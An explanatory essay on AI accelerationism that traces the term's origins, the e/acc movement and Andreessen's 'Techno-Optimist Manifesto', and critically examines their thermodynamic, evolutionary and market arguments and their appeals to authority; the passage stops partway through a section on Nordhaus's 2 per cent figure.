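# AI accelerationism: how the case for rapid AI development is argued in public

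## What is AI accelerationism, and who argues for it?

AI accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up the development of artificial intelligence, with little or no legal restriction. Its best-known advocates are the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter users started e/acc in 2022, and Andreessen published the most famous statement of the position in 2023. American officials and some heads of AI companies have also argued for speed, though often for different reasons. Opponents fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and want companies or governments to move more slowly. Accelerationists use "doomers" and "decels" (short for "decelerationists") as insults for these opponents.

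### A critic's word

The name "accelerationism" comes from science fiction. In Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), the Accelerationists are revolutionaries who want to advance their society by changing its relation to technology. According to Andy Beckett's 2017 history of the idea for the Guardian, Benjamin Noys, a critical theorist at the University of Chichester, borrowed the label in 2010.

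Noys used the term to criticize philosophers of the 1970s, most of them French, who had given up on resisting the market and hoped to push it so far and fast that capitalism would fall into crisis. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had supplied the slogan in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), where, citing Nietzsche, they proposed to "accelerate the process".

In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land took up these ideas at the University of Warwick. A group of staff and students, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, formed around him and mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. They described capitalism as a process that keeps overturning its own arrangements and is heading for a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence surpasses humanity and eliminates it. The group seems to have found this thrilling. It had fallen apart by the early 2000s, several years before the word "accelerationism"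 came into regular use, so its members, now the most famous accelerationists, were given the label only in retrospect.

Then the left claimed it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for "accelerationist politics", in which they argued that the left should take over the automation and infrastructure that capitalism had built and use them to get past capitalism. Noys replied with a book, *Malign Velocities* (2014). The objection there, according to the University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, was that accelerationists saw how insecure work had become but still expected technology to cure it, when the question was a political one. (The university wrote that document for Britain's national research assessment, which rewards proof of influence, and it makes the most of Noys's. Beckett's history gives the same date and the same origin for the term.)

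Violent far-right extremists also call themselves accelerationists, but they mean hastening social collapse through attacks, not speeding up AI development.

Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, considers the original movement more or less dead but finds it revived "in the upper levels of the corporate world" as e/acc, with ideas borrowed from Land and from science fiction. Noys takes this as a sign that the right-wing strain has outlived the others. E/acc's supporters acknowledge the borrowing, but they changed the ideas they borrowed, so it is less clear how much the borrowing proves about them.

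### How e/acc began and spread

The founders of effective accelerationism met in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. In a March 2023 conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), the user Beff Jezos recalled that he had worked in physics, opened anonymous accounts, and met another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, and a few others. They talked about the meaning of life and made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and of AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. "We bonded over that," Beff said. The name "effective accelerationism" is a dig at effective altruism, many of whose members regard AI as a threat to human survival.

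Beff announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022 and has since admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The first replies ranged from welcoming to baffled. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the movement's founders "absolutely bonkers".

A doctrine followed within two months, when *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) appeared on 10 July 2022. In bullet points, it describes life, intelligence and markets as products of thermodynamics. Its practical conclusion is that governments should leave new technologies to competition, since nobody at the top of a hierarchy can model a complex society well enough to steer it. This second argument owes little to physics and is close to a familiar case against central planning, so a reader can accept it while doubting everything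 the notes claim about entropy.

For some months e/acc remained an in-joke, though it also had a philosophy. Its audience grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when worry about AI spread from a subculture to front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than a thousand people signed at the start, many of them AI specialists. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

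An essay in The New Atlantis describes e/acc's popularity as a reaction to AI engineers raising the alarm about their own work before any harm was visible. Technologists had usually promoted new technologies while outsiders worried about them. The essay argues that the movement appealed to many people outside AI because it pushed back against a decade of public hostility to the whole tech industry. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the people who added "e/acc" to their Twitter names or profiles: Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and founders of software companies such as Notion and Intercom. But the essay is sympathetic to the movement and doesn't count its supporters. Its only figure for their politics comes from an informal Twitter poll, in which self-described effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right.

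The same essay notes, contrary to a common caricature, that Beff and bayeslord have both repeatedly said they support alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human aims. But they reject fear as the main guide to innovation. Bayeslord compared alignment to "reliability engineering" and called it valuable, then wished for "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". It is fairer to criticize the founders for rarely mentioning in their memes that AI could malfunction than to accuse them of denying it. The musician Grimes, who is comfortable in these circles, told them in 2023 that their manner was frightening people at non-profits into agitating for regulation.

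In December 2023, Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* identified the person behind the leading e/acc account, Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who had founded an AI hardware company, Extropic, in 2022. The magazine had matched biographical details and commissioned a comparison of voice recordings, which found the voice about three million times more likely to be Verdon's than any other speaker's. Verdon confirmed that he ran the account. Forbes justified naming him by citing the account's growing influence, although e/acc describes itself as leaderless. The account had about 67,100 followers at the time, according to Studio Dirt, but that figure measures its audience rather than the movement's membership.

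Verdon told Forbes that anyone founding an ideology in the age of social media has "got to engineer it to be viral". In an interview preserved as AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, Verdon argues that memes shape culture, culture shapes what people buy and vote for, and those choices decide which technologies get built, so an engineer who ignores culture leaves it to opponents. The public style of e/acc, including its jokes, is therefore part of the project and deserves study as such. This doesn't show that Verdon is insincere, since people who believe something also want it to spread.

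### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also called a16z. On 16 October 2023 the firm's website published his *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which brought accelerationism to people who had never heard of Beff Jezos. Andreessen calls the position techno-optimism. It holds that technology is the main source of human progress, and perhaps the only lasting one.

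The manifesto runs to more than 5,000 words in fifteen short parts, the first two titled "Lies" and "Truth". Most of the rest consists of one- or two-sentence paragraphs that begin "We believe". Some of these give arguments from economics, and others are assertions without argument. The main argument, made in the parts on technology and markets, is that growth comes from population, natural resources or technology, that the first two have limits, and that everything therefore depends on technology, which free markets are the best way to organise. Later parts praise energy, abundance and courage, and one lists "The Enemy", which includes "tech ethics", "existential risk" and the precautionary principle (roughly, the rule that protection should not wait for full proof of harm). Instead of footnotes, the manifesto has a list of more than fifty "patron saints". The list begins with @BasedBeffJezos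 and @bayeslord and later includes Nick Land, along with living economists and a character from an Ayn Rand novel.

Andreessen openly uses the older word, "accelerationism", and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Nearly all of his specific discussion of AI is in one of the text's fifteen parts, "Intelligence", and he names no AI law that Congress should pass or repeal. He sets out general beliefs about technology and leaves the reader to apply them to AI. This leaves a gap, because someone could accept everything he writes about electric lighting and vaccines and still think that AI differs from them in some way that matters.

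Roberts (2023), an editor at Fortune, found the manifesto more notable for its style than its substance and called Andreessen an expert provocateur. In early 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) presented Andreessen as the voice of effective accelerationism and contrasted him with the signatories of the extinction statement. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a podcast episode in which the two partners discuss the manifesto.

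Andreessen is a venture capital investor, which gives him a financial interest in this debate. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and make money when those companies grow, so rules that slow technology companies down are likely to cost them money. A notice at the foot of the manifesto attributes the views to the individual author, not the firm, and warns readers not to base investment decisions on them, but this is standard wording and doesn't remove the interest. That interest is a reason to check his claims, though they may still be true, just as people who profit from vaccines are right that vaccines work.

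### Who wants speed now, and why

The current camps in the AI debate do not line up with the political parties. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, points out that Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator, took the same side on an AI bill. Justen discloses at the outset working for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, which has paid for much of the research on AI risk. At least four groups have argued for rapid AI development, and their different reasons would lead them to disagree if circumstances changed.

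The e/acc founders want civilisation to grow, whether or not humans carry it on. Verdon told Forbes that the goal was to increase civilisation's "scope and scale", measured by the energy it produces and consumes. Fortune (2023) summed up the movement's ethics as the belief that the only justifiable course is to advance technology, almost regardless of the consequences. In the founding notes, Beff says he has no special loyalty to biological life and expects intelligence to move to other materials to reach the stars.

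Venture investors such as Andreessen want markets to make people prosperous. Their position is easy to confuse with e/acc because the two share heroes and vocabulary. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, but while the Warwick group imagined the machine discarding humanity, Andreessen insists in his manifesto that "the techno-capital machine works for us". If AI systems one day ran a vast and energetic civilisation in which humans had no part, that could count as a success by the standard of Beff's notes, but it would be a disaster by the manifesto's. Refuting one position therefore does not refute the other, and knowing that both draw on Land is little help in judging either.

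Officials in Washington argue for rapid AI development on national grounds. In its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, the White House argues for removing regulation so that the United States can dominate its rivals, above all China. Anyone who reasons this way should want AI to advance faster in the United States and more slowly elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in Andreessen's manifesto that technology is "universalist", though he also wants America and its allies to be strong.

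Some leaders of AI laboratories have argued for speed on grounds of safety. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that it might be safer to reach very capable AI early. If the breakthrough came late, he reasoned, far stronger systems could follow suddenly because a large stock of unused computing power would already exist. Progress after an early breakthrough would be more gradual, giving society time to adapt. Altman signed the extinction statement three months later. This is consistent with his argument, which treats speed as a way to lower the risk and no longer holds if speed raises it.

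This last group has since come to favour a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for one at the frontier of AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported that December in "AI leaders beg". The effort, now called pacing, puts several builders of the most advanced systems at odds with the investors and officials who want no such limit. Others reject the choice between fast and slow, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His "d/acc" would selectively speed up defensive and decentralising technologies.

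### Framing, and how to judge it

Framing an issue means presenting it so that some considerations stand out and others go unnoticed. This is unavoidable, since every description leaves something out. In the classic demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain option. When a second group was given the same programmes described in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble.

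A framing's persuasiveness is not evidence for or against the claim it presents, since both true and false claims can be put well. Polls and experiments can test whether a framing persuades people. To judge the argument, one has to restate it without the imagery, then ask whether its premises are true and whether the conclusion follows.

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". Many people believe that sharks suffocate when they stop swimming, so the comparison makes any pause look fatal. The underlying economic claim is that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it has, and decays. One of the manifesto's own epigraphs provides some evidence against the strong form of this claim. In it, the writer Marian Tupy observes that somebody born in Sumer in 4000 BC would have found the England of the Norman Conquest quite familiar, which suggests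 that human society survived about five thousand years of very slow growth. A defender can fairly answer that those centuries were poor and violent, and that many of their states did collapse, but this supports a weaker claim than the slogan. Even the weaker claim is about growth in general, and does not show that a particular AI system should come out this year rather than next.

The 2023 extinction statement is also a framing. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which makes a possible danger seem as serious as two that have already killed many people. It gives no probability of extinction and does not explain how extinction would happen, so readers must look elsewhere for arguments about whether the comparison is justified.

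## Does physics favour acceleration, as the founders of e/acc say?

The founders of effective accelerationism hold that thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should help it along. Two terms carry most of the argument. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it rises when free energy degrades into lukewarm heat. In their 2022 notes Beff and bayeslord left some links for the reader to supply. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

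1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. The founders take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation, and conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted in this way.
2. Life is a case of this, because more copies of an organism use up free energy faster. Evolution follows as a special case.
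3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism find patterns that help it get resources. At a large enough scale, intelligence becomes conscious.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
5. Such a system adapts faster the more variety it contains. Central control suppresses variety, and the people in charge can't model society well enough to make up for the loss.
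6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe", leave new technologies to competition, and speed the whole process up.

### What the physics shows

A dropped glass shatters, and the pieces never jump back together, although the laws of motion allow it. In 1999 Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, gave an exact formula for how lopsided such processes are. It applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while something outside pushes on it, such as gas in a cylinder with a moving piston:

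P_F(+s) / P_R(−s) = e^s

The top of the fraction is the probability that the process produces an amount of entropy s, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The bottom is the probability that the same process, run backwards, removes that amount. For one unit of entropy, the forward version is about 2.7 times as likely, and for ten units, about 22,000 times as likely. When friction turns one joule of energy into heat at room temperature, it produces more than 10^20 units, so nobody will ever see billiard balls roll back into the triangle.

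(The founders call this the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which runs two results together. As *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) explains, relations of this type are exact, whereas the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds only approximately, for small disturbances. Nothing in their argument depends on the label.)

Crooks's formula compares a process with its own reverse. E/acc needs a comparison between different futures, and England, working at MIT, set out to provide one. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large collection of particles under a changing outside force, and ask which of two outcomes, A or B, is likelier after a fixed time. Starting from Crooks's formula and adding some approximations, they arrive at:

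ln(p_A / p_B) ≈ Δ ln Ω + Δ ln r + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes are more likely, other things being equal. The return probability r is the chance of getting back to the start in the same time. A high r favours an outcome because it means the barriers in between are low. Ψ is the average heat released on the way there, expressed as entropy, and Φ measures how erratic that release is.

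Dissipative adaptation concerns the last two terms. If A and B are equal in other respects, the one that forms through a larger and steadier release of heat is more likely. Some arrangements absorb more energy from the outside force than others, much as a swing goes higher when somebody pushes in time with it. Matter can therefore come to look fitted to whatever is driving it, without genes or reproduction. Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that can hop left or right over equal barriers. They make the left side oscillate in a way that keeps the return equally hard from both sides. If the barrier is ten times the typical thermal energy, a hop to the left becomes up to 150 times as likely as a hop to the right, and the leftward hops release heat. They also point to an experiment in which silver nanorods, assembling under coloured light, came to resonate at that light's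 frequency. The idea is respectable physics with some support.

This result falls well short of establishing the founders' first step. Perunov and colleagues themselves deny that the path with the most dissipation must be the most likely, since large fluctuations can cancel its advantage. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the concept "still somewhat controversial" for actual physical systems. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but it need not be more likely than a different path from the same start. Marsh also cites a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which a toy chemical mixture absorbed a lot of energy, changed irreversibly, and ended up worse at absorbing energy than before. The equation measures the heat released on the way to an outcome, while the founders' claim is about how much energy matter will capture after reaching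 that outcome.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation and applies it to larger systems. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does bare soil, at about the same rate. Mercury absorbs and emits about as much solar energy in total as Earth does, but has no life. Whether life appears depends on chemistry, temperature and barriers, which England's equation includes in terms that nobody can calculate for a planet. The equation also assumes an external force, and as far as anyone knows, none acts on the universe as a whole. The post adds that if the aim were to produce entropy, the best plan would be to throw everything into a black hole, which would produce far more entropy than letting bacteria grow on the same material.

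In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, who shares much of Verdon's outlook, Guillaume Verdon (Beff) proposes measuring progress by the free energy that a civilisation captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. This would answer the point about black holes, since nothing inside one captures and uses energy in that way. But England's equation has no term for maintenance, growth or usefulness, so support for this measure has to come from elsewhere. Beff and bayeslord had already switched from entropy to utility in their 2022 notes. Near the start, they write that matter converts free energy "to more entropy", and near the end that civilisation converts it "to utility", but they give no argument connecting the two. Verdon says he hopes to set out the framework more formally in peer-reviewed papers, with collaborators from the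 circle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

### Variety and fitness

The founders' case for variety rests on Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result in population genetics. In its simplest form, the theorem says that selection raises a population's average fitness each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1.0 and the other half 1.2, meaning that they leave offspring in that ratio. The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the average should rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, because the fitter half produces 1.2/2.2, or 54.5 per cent, of the next generation, which brings the new average to 1.109. If everyone had the same fitness, the variance would be zero and selection would not raise the average.

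Beff and bayeslord infer from this that societies should keep variety high in everything, including technology. But fitness in the theorem means success in reproducing. A strain of flu that spreads faster is fitter, and so, by analogy, is a scam that recruits more victims. A market in AI products selects for whatever makes them spread, which often but not always overlaps with what benefits people.

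Variance also isn't valuable in itself. Replacing the 1.0 variant above with one of fitness 0.6 raises the variance ninefold, to 0.09. The mean then rises by 0.1 in a generation, but only from 0.9 to 1.0, which is still below the first population's starting mean. Similarly, a rule that keeps the worst products off the market lowers variance but may still leave everybody better off.

### From what happens to what is good

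Even if physics did favour large, intelligent civilisations, it would not follow that anyone should build one. David Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher, observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. An argument about what people should do needs at least one premise about what is good or right. The phrase "will of the universe" does not supply one, because the universe has no wishes. For most of history, a large share of children died of natural causes before they grew up, and nobody thinks that doctors did wrong by preventing such deaths. A reader commenting under the founders' notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the ecosystem could use her nutrients.

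Thermodynamics has also inspired different advice. In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" to waste no free energy and make the best use of it, as *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) asks whether to halt the growth of computing and answers with "an unequivocal no", arguing that such growth is a physical imperative. The equations of thermodynamics contain neither Ostwald's preference for thrift nor the newer paper's preference for expansion.

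Verdon gives his fullest reply in the Manifold interview. He argues that pain signals a danger of dying, so pain and pleasure are "biased and noisy" estimates of how likely one is to persist. He says people who pursue pleasure for its own sake end up with slot machines and drugs. He thinks it would be better to aim at persistence directly and measure it with physical quantities that don't depend on human prejudice. He likens complaints that this isn't human-centred enough to yelling at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre.

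Evolution probably did shape pain as a warning, and a life of pure stimulation strikes most people as a poor one. But the origin of a feeling doesn't settle what is worth having. Sexual desire, for example, exists because it led to children, yet couples who use contraception are not mistaken about what they want.

Verdon doesn't hold to persistence consistently either. When Hsu asks him to picture a future in which his opponents win, he describes a world government that controls everyone through a single AI. He would "rather die than let that outcome happen", he says, and calls it "no way to live". He also predicts that an asteroid would eventually finish off such a state, but his objection clearly doesn't wait for the asteroid. He had made a similar concession earlier, in a debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*,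 he admitted at least once that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. (Mowshowitz is a critic, and complains that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and sweeping ones.)

Once Verdon grants this, he is making the ordinary case that energy and growth are good because of what they do for people and perhaps for other minds. That may well be true. Whether faster AI development serves those ends is a question about AI, which the second law of thermodynamics does little to answer.

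### If it will happen anyway, why help?

Thermodynamics can permit a change without setting its speed. Paper releases energy when it burns in oxygen, but a book can sit in a library for centuries without catching fire. In England's equation, the result depends on the barriers and the time allowed, and in human affairs the barriers include laws, budgets and choices. A tendency towards larger civilisations over millions of years would be compatible with a pause of ten or a hundred years, and with dead ends. The LessWrong post points out that if a system can drop irreversibly into a lifeless state in one step, it may never leave that state on any realistic timescale, however well living things dissipate energy.

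The same post disputes the tendency's supposed strength. Somebody who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose whether to follow the tendency, it can't be very strong.

Verdon answers in the Manifold interview that progress is inevitable but no one is guaranteed a place in it. He argues that every path will be explored by someone and that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't, so the choice is to "accelerate or die". He says people can still avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". He also claims that accelerationists have an evolutionary advantage, since their ideas and genes are more likely to survive than those of a pessimist in a bunker.

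This is coherent, because people may have reason to adapt to a process they can't stop. But on this view, acceleration is prudent only if it improves the odds of survival. The people Verdon calls doomers deny that it does, and no theorem about entropy can settle the disagreement. Verdon also doesn't consistently treat acceleration as inevitable. In the same interview he warns that a world government could stifle progress, and says that if nobody had campaigned as e/acc did, "we would have pretty bad outcomes". If regulators could stop the process and campaigners could rescue it, it isn't inevitable in any sense that matters for policy.

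### Would the winners be conscious?

An AI civilisation might capture enormous amounts of energy without containing any conscious being to enjoy it. Beff and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about such "zombie" intelligence, which they say would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds. They support this only by assuming that consciousness appears once intelligence is large enough.

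Selection acts on what a thing does. If two machines behave identically and only one of them has experiences, they capture the same energy, so neither has an advantage. If the experiences require extra computation, the machine without them has the advantage. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without, as far as anyone can tell, any inner life. The founders could still be right, because it may be impossible to build a machine that does everything a conscious mind does without making it conscious. But this is an open question in the philosophy of mind, and measuring energy flows won't answer it. Verdon says in the Manifold interview that whether machines are conscious is only now getting close to being seriously debated.

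Whether machines can be conscious matters more for e/acc than for most views, because its founders hope for machine minds. If consciousness disappeared in the move to machines, energy use could keep rising even after everything that made the project worthwhile was gone.

### Control, variety and local knowledge

Physics aside, the founders' case against central control is close to that of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no planner can collect it all. Beff and bayeslord add, from engineering, that officials see only part of what is happening and that reports lose detail as they travel up a hierarchy. They also argue that officials rely on models simple enough for people to understand, while the society they are trying to steer is chaotic, so small errors grow. In their view, a hierarchy also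 has a single point of failure, because whoever corrupts the top controls everything below.

In the Manifold interview, Verdon develops the point about experiment by arguing that a market lets many people search at once, and some of them find things no committee would have looked for. His example is his own company, which is trying to rebuild computer chips on different physical principles. He thinks somebody should try this whether or not it works. This is a serious argument and a good reason to distrust any regulator who claims to know in advance which uses of AI will turn out valuable.

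Hsu objects on the critics' behalf that they would take as much variety as they could get, provided that somebody cut the risk of things going very badly wrong for humans. Verdon replies that "you can't make that trade", because unpredictable extremes are also where disruptive inventions come from. That is sometimes true, but societies often make the trade. Bankruptcy law limits what a failed entrepreneur can lose, which probably encourages experiments. Drug trials start with a few volunteers and expand as the evidence comes in, so a bad drug harms dozens of people instead of millions.

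When a start-up goes bankrupt, its rivals can learn from the failure, but a large enough disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. A gamble that doubles a civilisation's wealth 99 times in 100 and destroys the civilisation the other time has a very high average return, but a civilisation that takes it a hundred times has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Leahy pressed this sort of point on Verdon in their debate, and participants in a LessWrong discussion, *My Thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy Debate*, argue over whether it was fair. One sets out the reply that technology has caused no such disaster since the industrial revolution began, so the sensible course is to carry on. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because any civilisation able to examine its record has survived so far. Another participant complains, it seems rightly, that Leahy assumed AI was a technology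 that carries this kind of risk when he needed to show it. The disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause an irreversible loss, and general arguments about variance don't establish that probability.

Prices also carry much less information about harm to third parties than about what buyers want and sellers can supply. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds e/acc's "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology, and compares it to managing 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. That criticism is a little unfair to anyone who accepts courts and liability law, but the gap in what prices convey is real. A company can use local knowledge to learn what its customers will pay for and still not know whether a stranger will use its model to attack a hospital's computers.

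Verdon says in the Manifold interview that he used to want no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is necessary. He reasons that because so little information reaches the top, those at the top should exert only a little control. His model is the Federal Reserve, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He accepts that some AI regulation might fit this pattern, but he thinks no current proposal does and would prefer no regulation until people work out how the technology behaves.

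Ignorance about AI is a weak argument for having no regulation in the meantime. The companies that build AI are as ignorant about it as the officials who might restrain them, and that is at least as good a reason to release systems slowly as to leave them unregulated. Depending on how governments wrote it, a rule on pacing could also be fairly simple, of the kind Verdon says he could accept.

The argument from local knowledge supports dispersing AI more than it supports speeding it up. Verdon does want AI dispersed, and favours open-source models and many competing laboratories because he fears what a single company or state could do with AI far ahead of everyone else's. But a race among three or four giant firms can be both very fast and highly centralised, and a slower field with many more builders might fit Hayek's argument better.

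## Whose authority do accelerationists invoke, and how do they discredit critics?

Most people can't check a fluctuation theorem or a model of economic growth, so they have to decide whom to trust. Accelerationists give them a long list of thinkers to admire and reasons to discount people who worry about AI.

Trusting experts is often reasonable. A patient who takes a cardiologist's advice about chest pain is not committing a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who specialised in everyday argument, tried to separate good appeals to authority from bad ones. In *Media Argumentation* he lists six questions to ask before accepting a claim on an expert's word:

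1. How credible is this person as an expert?
2. Does the claim belong to the field in which the person is an expert?
3. What did the person actually say, and does it imply the claim?
4. Is the person trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence does the person have?

Asking one of these questions puts the burden of proof back on whoever made the appeal, and the appeal loses its weight until they answer. Laypeople can make some progress this way without mastering the field, and Marin, in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion in Contexts of Political Deliberation*, treats Walton's approach as a practical way for them to assess an expert's bias. However, *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) points out that the questions require knowing who is expert in which area, and laypeople may be unsure of that. The questions are still worth asking because, as Walton stresses in *Appeal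 to Expert Opinion*, expert opinion can overwhelm people's own judgement even when the experts are divided.

### The patron saints

Andreessen closes his manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism". He offers them "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist too.

About twenty of them are economists or economic historians, and seven have won Nobel prizes: Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman, Paul Romer, William Nordhaus and Joel Mokyr in economics, Richard Feynman in physics and Bertrand Russell in literature. Most economists agree with Andreessen that technology drives long-run growth.

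The list carries much less authority on AI. Ray Kurzweil has worked on AI for decades, and Guillaume Verdon, listed as @BasedBeffJezos, builds hardware for it. Most of the others, including Andy Warhol, have never worked on it. Many died before it existed, and none became known for studying how it might go wrong.

John Galt is a fictional character, so he can't be an expert in anything. He is the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, an inventor who leads a strike of productive people against the state. The newsletter The Free Market Futurist interprets the entry as a coy way of naming Rand. That is probably right, and the entry may be partly a joke, but Galt's success in the novel is evidence only of what Rand believed.

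Andreessen paraphrases the *Manifesto of Futurism*, which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published in 1909, in a passage that includes the line "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". He attributes the passage only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". Marinetti's original line was about poetry. A few lines later Marinetti glorified war as the world's only hygiene, and ten years later he helped write the founding manifesto of Italian Fascism. Borrowing a sentence from Marinetti doesn't make anybody a fascist, and Andreessen's version is about conquering ignorance. But a reader who doesn't recognise the sentence has no way to look up what the source said or why, and nothing connects it to Marinetti's name, which appears much later in the list.

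Several of the saints Andreessen names said things that fit poorly with his manifesto. *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (Farrell, 2023) notes that Hayek fiercely criticised what he called the "religion of the engineers". Andreessen cites Hayek against central planning, which Hayek did oppose, but in *The Road to Serfdom* Hayek also accepted rules that ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use, and thought them compatible with competition. Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had no pretensions to originate anything, which seems to conflict with Andreessen's line that AI is "literally making sand think". Russell is the strangest choice, because the manifesto lists "existential risk" as an enemy, and in 1955 he and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons might put an end to the human race.

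Andreessen's "patron saints" also disagree with one another. Kurzweil expects accelerating returns from technology to end in a singularity. Nordhaus tested that idea against economic data in a 2021 paper and concluded that the singularity was not near. His data came from before ChatGPT, so the result may no longer hold. Outside Andreessen's list, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new machines have often failed to raise workers' wages for decades at a time. They shared the economics Nobel the following year. Andreessen's claim that technology "drives wages up, not down" may be right over the long run, but not all experts agree with it.

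If Andreessen's list is only recommended reading, it doesn't support any particular claim in the manifesto. A reader who doubts one claim would have to read dozens of authors to find out which of them was supposed to back it up. A defender could fairly say that a manifesto is not a journal article, and that Andreessen is inviting people to read rather than telling them to defer. He can cite evidence when he wants to, as he did four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which is full of links.

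The manifesto also attacks "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" and quotes Feynman, a Nobel laureate, on the ignorance of experts. Andreessen objects to experts who are unelected, unaccountable and insulated from the consequences of their decisions, so he can draw on economists without quite contradicting himself, since one can learn from them without wanting them to govern. But his objection also applies to the investors and founders who decide when to release an AI system, though he doesn't extend it to them. Nobody elected them either, and if the system harms strangers, the strangers bear most of the consequences.

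### Who keeps the gains from innovation

One of the manifesto's citations is specific enough to check. Andreessen cites Nordhaus as having shown that the creators of technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value and society gets the other 98 per cent. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", and adds "QED".

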